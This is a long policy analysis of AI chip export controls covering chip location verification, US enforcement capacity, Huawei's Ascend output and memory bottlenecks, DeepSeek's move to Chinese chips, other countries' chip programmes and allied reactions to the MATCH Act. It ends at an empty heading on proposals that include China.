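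A back door is a hidden way into a device that lets an outsider read its data or control it. Timing a reply does not require one, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that the software would not reveal which models a customer trains, what data they use or what computations the chips run. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also says that neither the method nor the bill requires a back door or a remote off switch. It says Nvidia's real problem is that foreign customers may not trust that location verification is different from a back door, and Nvidia could lose sales.

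The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang openly proposed built-in software that could disable a chip outside its approved location. A Chinese buyer may reasonably think that a government able to require location software could later require an off switch, delivered through the same update channel. Even if its designers are honest, any code that answers messages from outside can also contain mistakes that hackers exploit.

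Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, lets customers examine what the software does. It doesn't prove that the hardware has no hidden functions, which few customers could check. Publication will therefore probably satisfy a data centre operator in Malaysia much sooner than the Chinese government, which also has an industrial reason to steer its companies away from Nvidia.

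### Privacy and cost

A customer might object even to honest tracking. Marketplace (2025) reported the view that location checks are a level of surveillance many buyers would rightly dislike, and that difficulty getting American AI products encourages Chinese companies to invest in their own. The CAIS Action Fund replies that operators already track far more sensitive information about each GPU, including its temperature and power use. This reply addresses the amount of data better than it addresses who receives it, since a Saudi or Indian ministry may let an equipment supplier see its servers' temperatures and still not want the US government to have a list of its data centres. A system that reported only "outside China" would meet much of this objection but would be less useful to a registry.

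Estimates of the cost differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby TechNet called the act's requirements "burdensome" in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and asked for a feasibility review first. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over the 2.7 million H100s and H200s sold in 2024, that would be about 37 cents a chip. CSET uses the phrase "feasible but non-trivial", and its preferred system includes inspectors to follow up leads. The software would probably cost much less than salaries and travel for the people who investigate chips that don't respond, and much less than delays for honest customers if the system often raised false alarms.

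### Chips already sold

A new rule is hard to apply to chips already in use. Nvidia could add location verification to many of them by updating their firmware, the software built into the chip, but somebody has to install the update. An honest owner might do so to qualify for future purchases, but the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason not to. The March text of the Chip Security Act would cover a chip already in use only if its owner sold or moved it abroad.

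If sales keep doubling every nine months, the compute sold before a registry started would fall to roughly a quarter of the total after 18 months and an eighth after 27, even if none of the old chips wore out. But because training keeps getting more efficient, these untracked chips would remain a problem for enforcing a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities.

### The people who enforce the rules

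The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to act on whatever these systems found, but it had few people to do so when Grunewald and Fist examined it in 2025. Six export control officers covered East, South and South-East Asia, and one of them was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, the bureau reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Visiting all 117 data-centre projects in Malaysia, at one per working day, would take the South-East Asia officer more than five months, with no time for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia.

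The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent about $55 million on export enforcement across all controlled products in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that AI chip smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the whole bureau for 2026, a 64% increase. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward insiders who report violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. An employee who knows where a shipment went can save investigators months of work.

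Prosecutors have been more active recently. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But these cases punish people after the chips are gone, and neither department can do much to recover chips from inside China. Chinese law and an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate there.

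When the United States last tried to check every sale, about 700 visits to exported computers were overdue in January 2002. AI chips are far more numerous than those computers, so BIS would need automated checks to decide which owners to visit. It would also need enough officers to make the visits, because a system that flagged 1,000 unresponsive chips a month would be of little use to an agency with one person in the region.

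## Whether national chip industries will end the concentration of supply

The United States can attach conditions to AI chips because nearly all of them depend on American technology and come from a few factories in friendly countries. A Malaysian or Saudi data centre operator that objects to the conditions has almost nowhere else to buy. That would change if another country could make AI chips in quantity without American, Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean help. Several governments are paying for chip factories, but only China is trying to replace every foreign part of the supply chain.

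### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips. In 2025, Huawei made about 800,000 and Nvidia sold 4.5 million. The gap in computing power is much larger because each Ascend is far less powerful. Huawei's 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, which puts Huawei's total computing power at just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

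Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips in China. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (880,000 ÷ 0.8).

Much of this year's output depends on memory that Huawei may not be able to get again. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips as follows:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a slower, cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM, probably from CXMT, China's largest memory maker.
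- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American ban of December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

Only about one chip in six has HBM that China made. The table shows how much Huawei's output depends on where its memory comes from.

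| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output (million H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 | just under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 | about 1% |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times the Chinese supply | about 11 | about 11% |
| 2030, if Chinese memory makers expand very fast | 12 to 18 | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

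Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale in the fourth row implausible, since the memory alone would cost over $40 billion.

### Why China cannot yet make more

SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's new processor dies, has no EUV machines. Its older lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so they cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. Instead, SMIC splits a pattern into several parts and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each extra pass takes machine time and can be slightly misaligned. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

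China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

A difficult process also leaves more defects. If defects fall at random over a wafer, the share of dies without one is:

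Y = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and the share of working dies falls exponentially as the area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

Huawei responded by making its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950, its 2026 flagship, has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, this change would raise the share of good dies from 18% to 35%. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because many of them reportedly came from TSMC, through the Sophgo deception. The 950 handles some newer number formats better, but its TPP, the measure of performance in American law, is only about 8,000.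 That is a third less than the 910C's TPP of about 12,000 and half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

HBM currently limits production more than processors do. Chinese compances had built up about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the ban, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT makes HBM about two generations behind the best. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

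This would be rapid growth, but Nvidia is also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte, so Nvidia's supply supports nearly 200 times as much computing. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in calculation per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

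Huawei hopes to get around the lack of EUV after 2030 by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Both layers of a stack have to work, so at the defect rate above, only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would be usable. American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so China can still import them. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser layers in 2028.

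### What one large site shows

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. They calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips were inside.

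Four buildings at Horinger have enough cooling for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. One was not yet running, and the other three probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

Horinger also needs more electricity for the same work. If the four buildings have equal capacity, the three in use can supply about 215 megawatts, or 2.7 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency raises the cost of computing but limits it less strictly than the shortage of memory does. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's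 Daily Online, 2026) that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 367,000 H100s.

### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

For several years, Chinese AI companies bought Huawei's chips mainly when they could not get Nvidia's. DeepSeek has now moved a large part of its business to Huawei's chips. On 1 December 2026, it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on the Ascend 950, and said that these chips already handled substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These speeds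 are good for such long requests, but the system had already processed and stored most of the input from earlier requests.

DeepSeek also disclosed that, at its off-peak prices, each Ascend brought in 118 yuan an hour, against 318 yuan for a competing product, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码，披露线上运行数据* (2026). If the competitor was one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek's software also supports, the Ascend did about 37% as much paid work. That gap is much smaller than the difference in computing speed, as Nvidia's B300 can do almost seven times as many 4-bit operations a second. Answering users depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the B300 reads memory only twice as fast as the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about half as much as a B300, so the Ascend may not be far behind in how much of this work it does for its price.

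Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In 2026 Huawei announced that its chips had done part of the training of V4 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 38,000 H100s, enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. But the South China Morning Post reported in 2026 that the leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

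DeepSeek plans to buy at least 160,000 more chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, and install them in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Together they would have about the same computing power as the chips now running at Horinger. The order would take at least half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, leaving at most 160,000 for all other customers.

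### How Beijing steers buyers to Chinese chips

Chinese companies would buy more of Nvidia's chips if their government let them. Beijing limits these purchases mostly through instructions to companies instead of published law. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Soon afterwards customs officers began checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia's chips. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Some provinces, including Inner Mongolia, have cut electricity prices for data centres with Chinese chips, which makes up for the cost of the extra power these chips need.

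In June 2026 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was drafting a larger programme, which would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. State telecom companies would operate most of the sites, and the network would link them into one system by 2028.

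These measures are a form of government oversight of the chip trade. Chinese officials decide which foreign chips may enter, inspect cargo and set conditions on who may use what, much as BIS does for exports. A company that has to justify an order for H200s tells its government how many it wants and for which data centre. The measures are meant to build up a domestic industry and reduce dependence on the United States, but the records they produce could also support a register of where the chips are.

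Compliance is patchy, even among public bodies. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company filings and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). Local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities were among the buyers. The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so it does not show how many chips arrived. It does suggest that local officials still want Nvidia's products despite American export controls and Chinese purchasing rules.

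### Chinese AI chips abroad

Huawei has so far exported few AI chips, and its publicly known foreign deals are mostly proposals. Malaysia's planned Chinese system is the furthest along. When Malaysia first considered it, Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* described it as the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. According to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, Huawei is also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, which led American officials to prepare a rival bid. Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, reported plans for a launch in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin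 America, cloud chief says*, reported that Huawei was considering Latin America too.

Some of these exports would still depend on foreign suppliers. Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. Epoch AI describes a teardown that found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in this chip. Partly for this reason, BIS warned companies in May 2025 that Huawei had probably obtained its Ascend chips in breach of US export rules and that using them could therefore also be a violation.

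Huawei can also serve foreigners without exporting any chips. Its cloud business opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). About two weeks earlier, a data centre on China's south coast began serving foreign customers with 950DTs. It cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). If the whole sum was spent on chips at $20,000 each, the data centre would have 7,500, equal to about 3,800 H100s. That is tiny by current standards, but enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in 100 days. A developer in a third country could rent these chips without approval from any exporting state. This is the reverse of the gap that BIS closed in November, which had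 let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's chips abroad.

### Other countries' chip programmes

Japan is trying to return to the most advanced chipmaking with Rapidus, a largely government-funded company that Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms founded in 2022. Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using a process from IBM and EUV machines from ASML. It would have to buy HBM for AI chips from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, although Micron makes some of its memory in Hiroshima. Rapidus's likely customers include Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI chips. If Rapidus succeeds, designers will have another foundry besides TSMC and Samsung, but the Dutch and American governments could still stop Rapidus.

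The European Union wants to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but its auditors projected in 2025 that it would reach only 11.7%. Most of its new capacity is for cars and industrial machines. TSMC's joint factory in Dresden, for example, will use processes several generations older than the H100's. In 2025 Intel cancelled a more advanced factory planned for Magdeburg. Intel runs EUV machines in Ireland, but it is an American company. The French firm SiPearl has designed a processor for European supercomputers, but it uses cores from Britain's Arm and is made by TSMC. Europe therefore adds no independent source of AI chips, and its power over the trade comes from ASML.

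India is further behind. Its first large chip factory, a Tata group project in Gujarat, will use technology from the Taiwanese foundry PSMC to make 28-nanometre and older chips for products such as cars and displays. An AI chip made that way would be too slow and use too much power to compete. India has many chip designers, but most work for foreign companies, and the country would need foreign factories, machines and HBM to make any advanced AI chip of its own.

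South Korea has the most complete industry of the four. Samsung by itself can make the processor, the HBM and the package. The country also has AI chip designers, including Rebellions, which uses Samsung's foundry, and FuriosaAI, which uses TSMC's. But Samsung depends on ASML's EUV machines, American factory equipment and American design software. The foreign direct product rule can therefore apply to a South Korean AI chip as easily as to a Taiwanese one.

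If these programmes succeed, they will spread production over more companies, so more governments will have to agree on any common rules. Taiwan and the United States could no longer settle most matters between themselves, and oversight by exporting countries would be harder to organise. But the programmes would not give refused buyers a way around that oversight, because every advanced factory outside China would still depend on ASML.

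### Whether export controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

Chinese accounts often trace the country's push for its own chips to American restrictions. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) starts in May 2019, when the United States blacklisted Huawei and many Chinese technology companies realised that they could suddenly lose access to a chip or an operating system. China's subsidies began earlier, but private companies, which had preferred the best foreign product, now had a reason to help Huawei improve.

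Software is the best evidence that the controls have this effect. An Epoch AI essay on Chinese computing described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Such software improves when demanding customers use it and report what fails, as American AI companies did for Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei those customers. DeepSeek has now published code that other companies can use to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it might never have written if it could have bought all the Blackwell chips it wanted. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have moved from running popular models to some training.

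A Huawei executive argued in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In September 2026 Eric Xu, who heads the company, said that Huawei's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported. Huawei has an interest in making both claims. Xu's is plausible, given how few of Nvidia's H200s have arrived, but Huawei could have a large share of a restricted market while China still had a severe shortage of chips.

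Suppose that China makes 1.1 million H100-equivalents in a year and imports 3 million H200s. It then has 4.1 million in total, 27% of which it made itself. If it imports nothing, it is 100% self-sufficient but has only 1.1 million, about a quarter as many. Export controls can therefore raise the share of its chips that China makes while reducing its computing power. When people disagree about whether the controls have failed, often one side is looking at the share and the other at the total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the gap in AI computing power is what matters, because the controls were always about AI, not about chips for their own sake.

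The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, uses the same scenario of 3 million H200s to argue for keeping the controls. It calculates that the sale would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates, by which a hundredfold increase from Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year. The claim holds only if Huawei's starting output is much lower, such as the 120,000 H100-equivalents it could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone.

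The hardware is stronger evidence that the controls have slowed China. Huawei's new chip is weaker than its last one because the company can no longer rely on TSMC's dies, and half of this year's chips have slow memory because there is not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The controls on chipmaking machines and memory seem to have caused this more than those on finished chips.

Looser controls would probably not end the Chinese effort either. Six months after Washington began to allow H200 sales, Beijing was drafting the plan for 80% Chinese technology. China may want self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, or Beijing may have learned from the earlier restrictions not to rely on American permission, which Washington could withdraw again. The timing alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

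### How much outside supply would defeat the exporters

The answer depends on what the oversight is for. If exporting states want to impose conditions on buyers in other countries, the concentration of supply would end only if China had enough spare chips to offer those buyers a real alternative. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would be about two-thirds of world sales in 2026 if its share has held, so world sales would total about 35 million. If buyers outside the United States and China take 18%, as they have since 2022, they will buy about 6.3 million. To supply half of that, China would have to export about 3 million a year, nearly three times its current production, and Chinese companies already want more chips than they can get.

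A single buyer could switch to Chinese chips much sooner. The 19,000 H100s that Malaysia's national project could afford are equivalent to about 38,000 Ascend 950s, or 2.5% of the chips Huawei makes. Beijing could supply a few such projects for diplomatic reasons, even during a shortage. Under Epoch AI's fast scenario for 2030, it could supply many, although foreign demand will also have grown by then. The exporters would lose their leverage over small government projects first and over large commercial data centres last, because the data centres need the most chips and the best ones.

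A worldwide limit on dangerous training runs is much easier to defeat. A run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, and China makes nearly four times that much computing power in a year. An exporters' registry that recorded every chip made outside China would cover about 97% of new AI compute in 2026. The remaining 3% would be enough for three such runs at once, if the chips' owners pooled them and could make them work together. By this test, Chinese production is already too large for the exporters to oversee the world's AI chips on their own.

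American officials cannot fill this information gap from outside China. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States declare that an Ascend chip made with American machines breaks its law, but SMIC does not report to BIS, and American officials cannot inspect its factory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that without better information the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power. Satellite images help in estimating the capacity of the largest sites, but the estimates are imprecise. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the difference is more than three times the number needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. The images also cannot show who is using the chips or for what.

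An international registry would therefore need China to report what its factories make and let somebody check. Chinese officials could probably already compile much of the registry from customs inspections, purchasing approvals and state-run data centres, but the exporting states cannot force them to share it.

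## Whether rival governments could oversee chips together

Outside China, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control nearly every difficult step in making an AI chip. If they pooled their records, they could account for most new chips without anyone else's help. They could not count the chips that China makes, so some researchers want an agreement that includes China. Governments have set up neither arrangement. The five exporters have coordinated mostly on sales of chipmaking machines, and in December 2026 they were arguing even about those.

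### What the allies control

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines, which print finer lines by projecting deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on such machines. The Netherlands extended the requirement to two older models in 2024 and to some measuring equipment in 2025. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

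A licence requirement still lets officials approve sales. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Most of those sales are of older machines that Dutch officials either license or do not control.

Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export blacklist in June 2025, after TSMC dies were found in Huawei's chips. Taiwanese companies now need their own government's permission to supply either firm. South Korea has relied more on American law. Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling HBM to China because of the US foreign direct product rule, and a South Korean government that objected to the restriction would have to raise it with the US government.

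### Wassenaar and Pax Silica

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the obvious place to agree common controls, but its 42 members decide by consensus, so any of them can veto a new entry on the common lists. Russia is a member and has made new entries very hard to agree since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Several members bypassed it in 2024 by separately adopting near-identical controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment. BIS then let American exporters ship these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Exporting states could use the same incentive for a chip registry by requiring less paperwork for chips sent to countries that keep good records.

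The United States signed the Pax Silica declaration of 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Later signers included Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The Dutch attended the first meeting but did not sign. The signers agreed to work together on supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, and to protect sensitive technology from undue outside access. The declaration is not binding and contains no common licensing rules or duty to report where chips go, but it brings several large chip buyers into one group with the countries that make them.

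### What the MATCH Act would do

Because the allies' export controls differ from America's, Dutch and Japanese companies can sometimes make sales that American law forbids their American competitors to make. The MATCH Act, one of three chip measures in the 2027 defence bill, would press allies to adopt the American rules and would apply American law to their companies if they refused. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced it on 2 April as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) treats the act's two main parts as independent mechanisms.

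| | Ban on key equipment | Ban on supplying certain factories |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Machines that China cannot make in volume at a comparable standard, including all immersion DUV machines | Any item that American export law covers or could cover |
| Destinations | Anywhere in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba | Factories that make advanced chips, and any linked to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese equipment maker |
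| Main exemption | Existing factories that belong to foreign companies | Existing foreign-owned factories, unless they have ties to the named firms |

The foreign-owned exemption matters to South Korea and Taiwan, since Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have factories in China.

The list of key equipment also includes the tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers in a stack of HBM. Because memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do, a complete ban on these tools could reduce the number of Chinese AI chips more than a ban on lithography machines would. The ban would most affect CXMT, which is trying to expand its HBM production twentyfold in three years.

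The bill covers foreign machines by ending the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American parts. It would apply to any machine with controlled American content, or with even one chip presumably made with American technology. Practically every modern machine contains such a chip.

Both bans cover servicing as well as sales. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repairs, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether on site or remote. Supporters consider the servicing ban essential because Chinese companies have already imported hundreds of older DUV machines. FDD Action (2026) argues that the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That depends on how long Chinese engineers could keep the machines running with stockpiled parts, which outsiders can only guess.

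The introduced version set this timetable, counted from the day the act became law:

1. Within 60 days, American officials list the key equipment and the Chinese factories.
2. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on their talks with allies.
3. Within 150 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name those that do not. They then impose American controls on exports from the countries they name.
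4. They may extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
5. The act expires after five years.

If the president signed such a law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the full extension. In 2023, after agreeing with Washington on much narrower controls, Japan took about six months to bring them into force and the Netherlands took about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met the fully extended one.

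Officials could lift the American controls from a country that later adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its controls. They would also have to update the lists of equipment and factories every year. No government would count chips under the act, but a registry would need an agreed list of the factories that make advanced chips.

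Congress has softened the bill since April. An amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the December defence bill was milder than the original but would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today.

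### How the allies and China reacted

The Dutch government has opposed the bill for months. It called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

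Sjoerdsma first wanted the measure removed from the defence bill, where it was much more likely to pass. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes his plan to raise it with other EU trade ministers, and a motion by ten Dutch legislators asking the government to have the European Commission publicly reject the bill's reach. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma then arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He had some reason for hope because the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had called the proposal too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year. But the text released on 8 December included the measure.

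The Dutch dispute is largely about who sets the controls. The Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 as well, but it introduced its own that year and has tightened them several times since. It might therefore accept much of what the act demands if it could set the terms itself. Chatham House also favours controls that allies build together, since people evade national ones by exploiting differences between countries' rules.

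ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious financial interest in that forecast, and China had started developing such technology well before the bill existed. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from a Shanghai company. A ban would give such a company more customers, but China would have to make chips without ASML's machines in the meantime.

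Japan has more companies at risk than the Netherlands, including Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon. Nikon is the only company outside China besides ASML that makes immersion machines. Japan also has to consider Chinese retaliation. When it planned its own chip-related export controls, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, as MNI's *China Pushes Back Against Japan's Semiconductor Threat* reports.

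China's Ministry of Commerce used almost the same words about the MATCH Act in April 2026, three days after a House committee approved it. The foreign ministry repeated the criticism in May, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. In July the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to all three chip measures and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The commerce ministry's threat is credible because China has already used its rare earths this way, and it could aim the next restriction at a Dutch or Japanese company instead of an American one.

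American toolmakers, on the other hand, stand to gain if their foreign competitors face the same rules, and those that have already lost Chinese customers have good reason to want the same for their rivals. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* promotes the bill partly as a way to let American firms compete on equal terms. Commercial pressure can therefore widen controls as well as loosen them.

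### The countries that chips pass through

Malaysian officials can search a warehouse in Johor, the Malaysian state where many data centres stand, but exporters cannot. Until July 2025, sending an American AI chip from Malaysia to China might break American law without breaking Malaysian law. That month, the Malaysian trade ministry began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export, trans-ship or transit any high-performance American AI chip. Malaysian customs officers and prosecutors can now act on shipments that only BIS could pursue before.

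The permits apply when a chip leaves or passes through the country. Malaysia does not require owners to show that a chip is still in its data centre, and smugglers will not apply for a permit. The permit rule also does not cover Huawei's chips, although Malaysia may soon use them in a government system.

Singapore's trade minister said in February 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce other states' unilateral export measures, but would not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. Days later, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. A buyer who openly sent chips to China might not have committed fraud, so this approach depends on sellers asking who will use the chips.

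Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the November 2026 rule but also asked Washington to clarify it, and Singapore has helped BIS investigate Megaspeed. Both governments cooperate on particular cases but avoid a general promise to enforce American law. That may be as much as Washington can get from countries that also trade heavily with China. BIS would need more people abroad to widen this cooperation. On the day it approved the MATCH Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also passed a bill to station more export control officers in foreign regions, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

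### Proposals that include China

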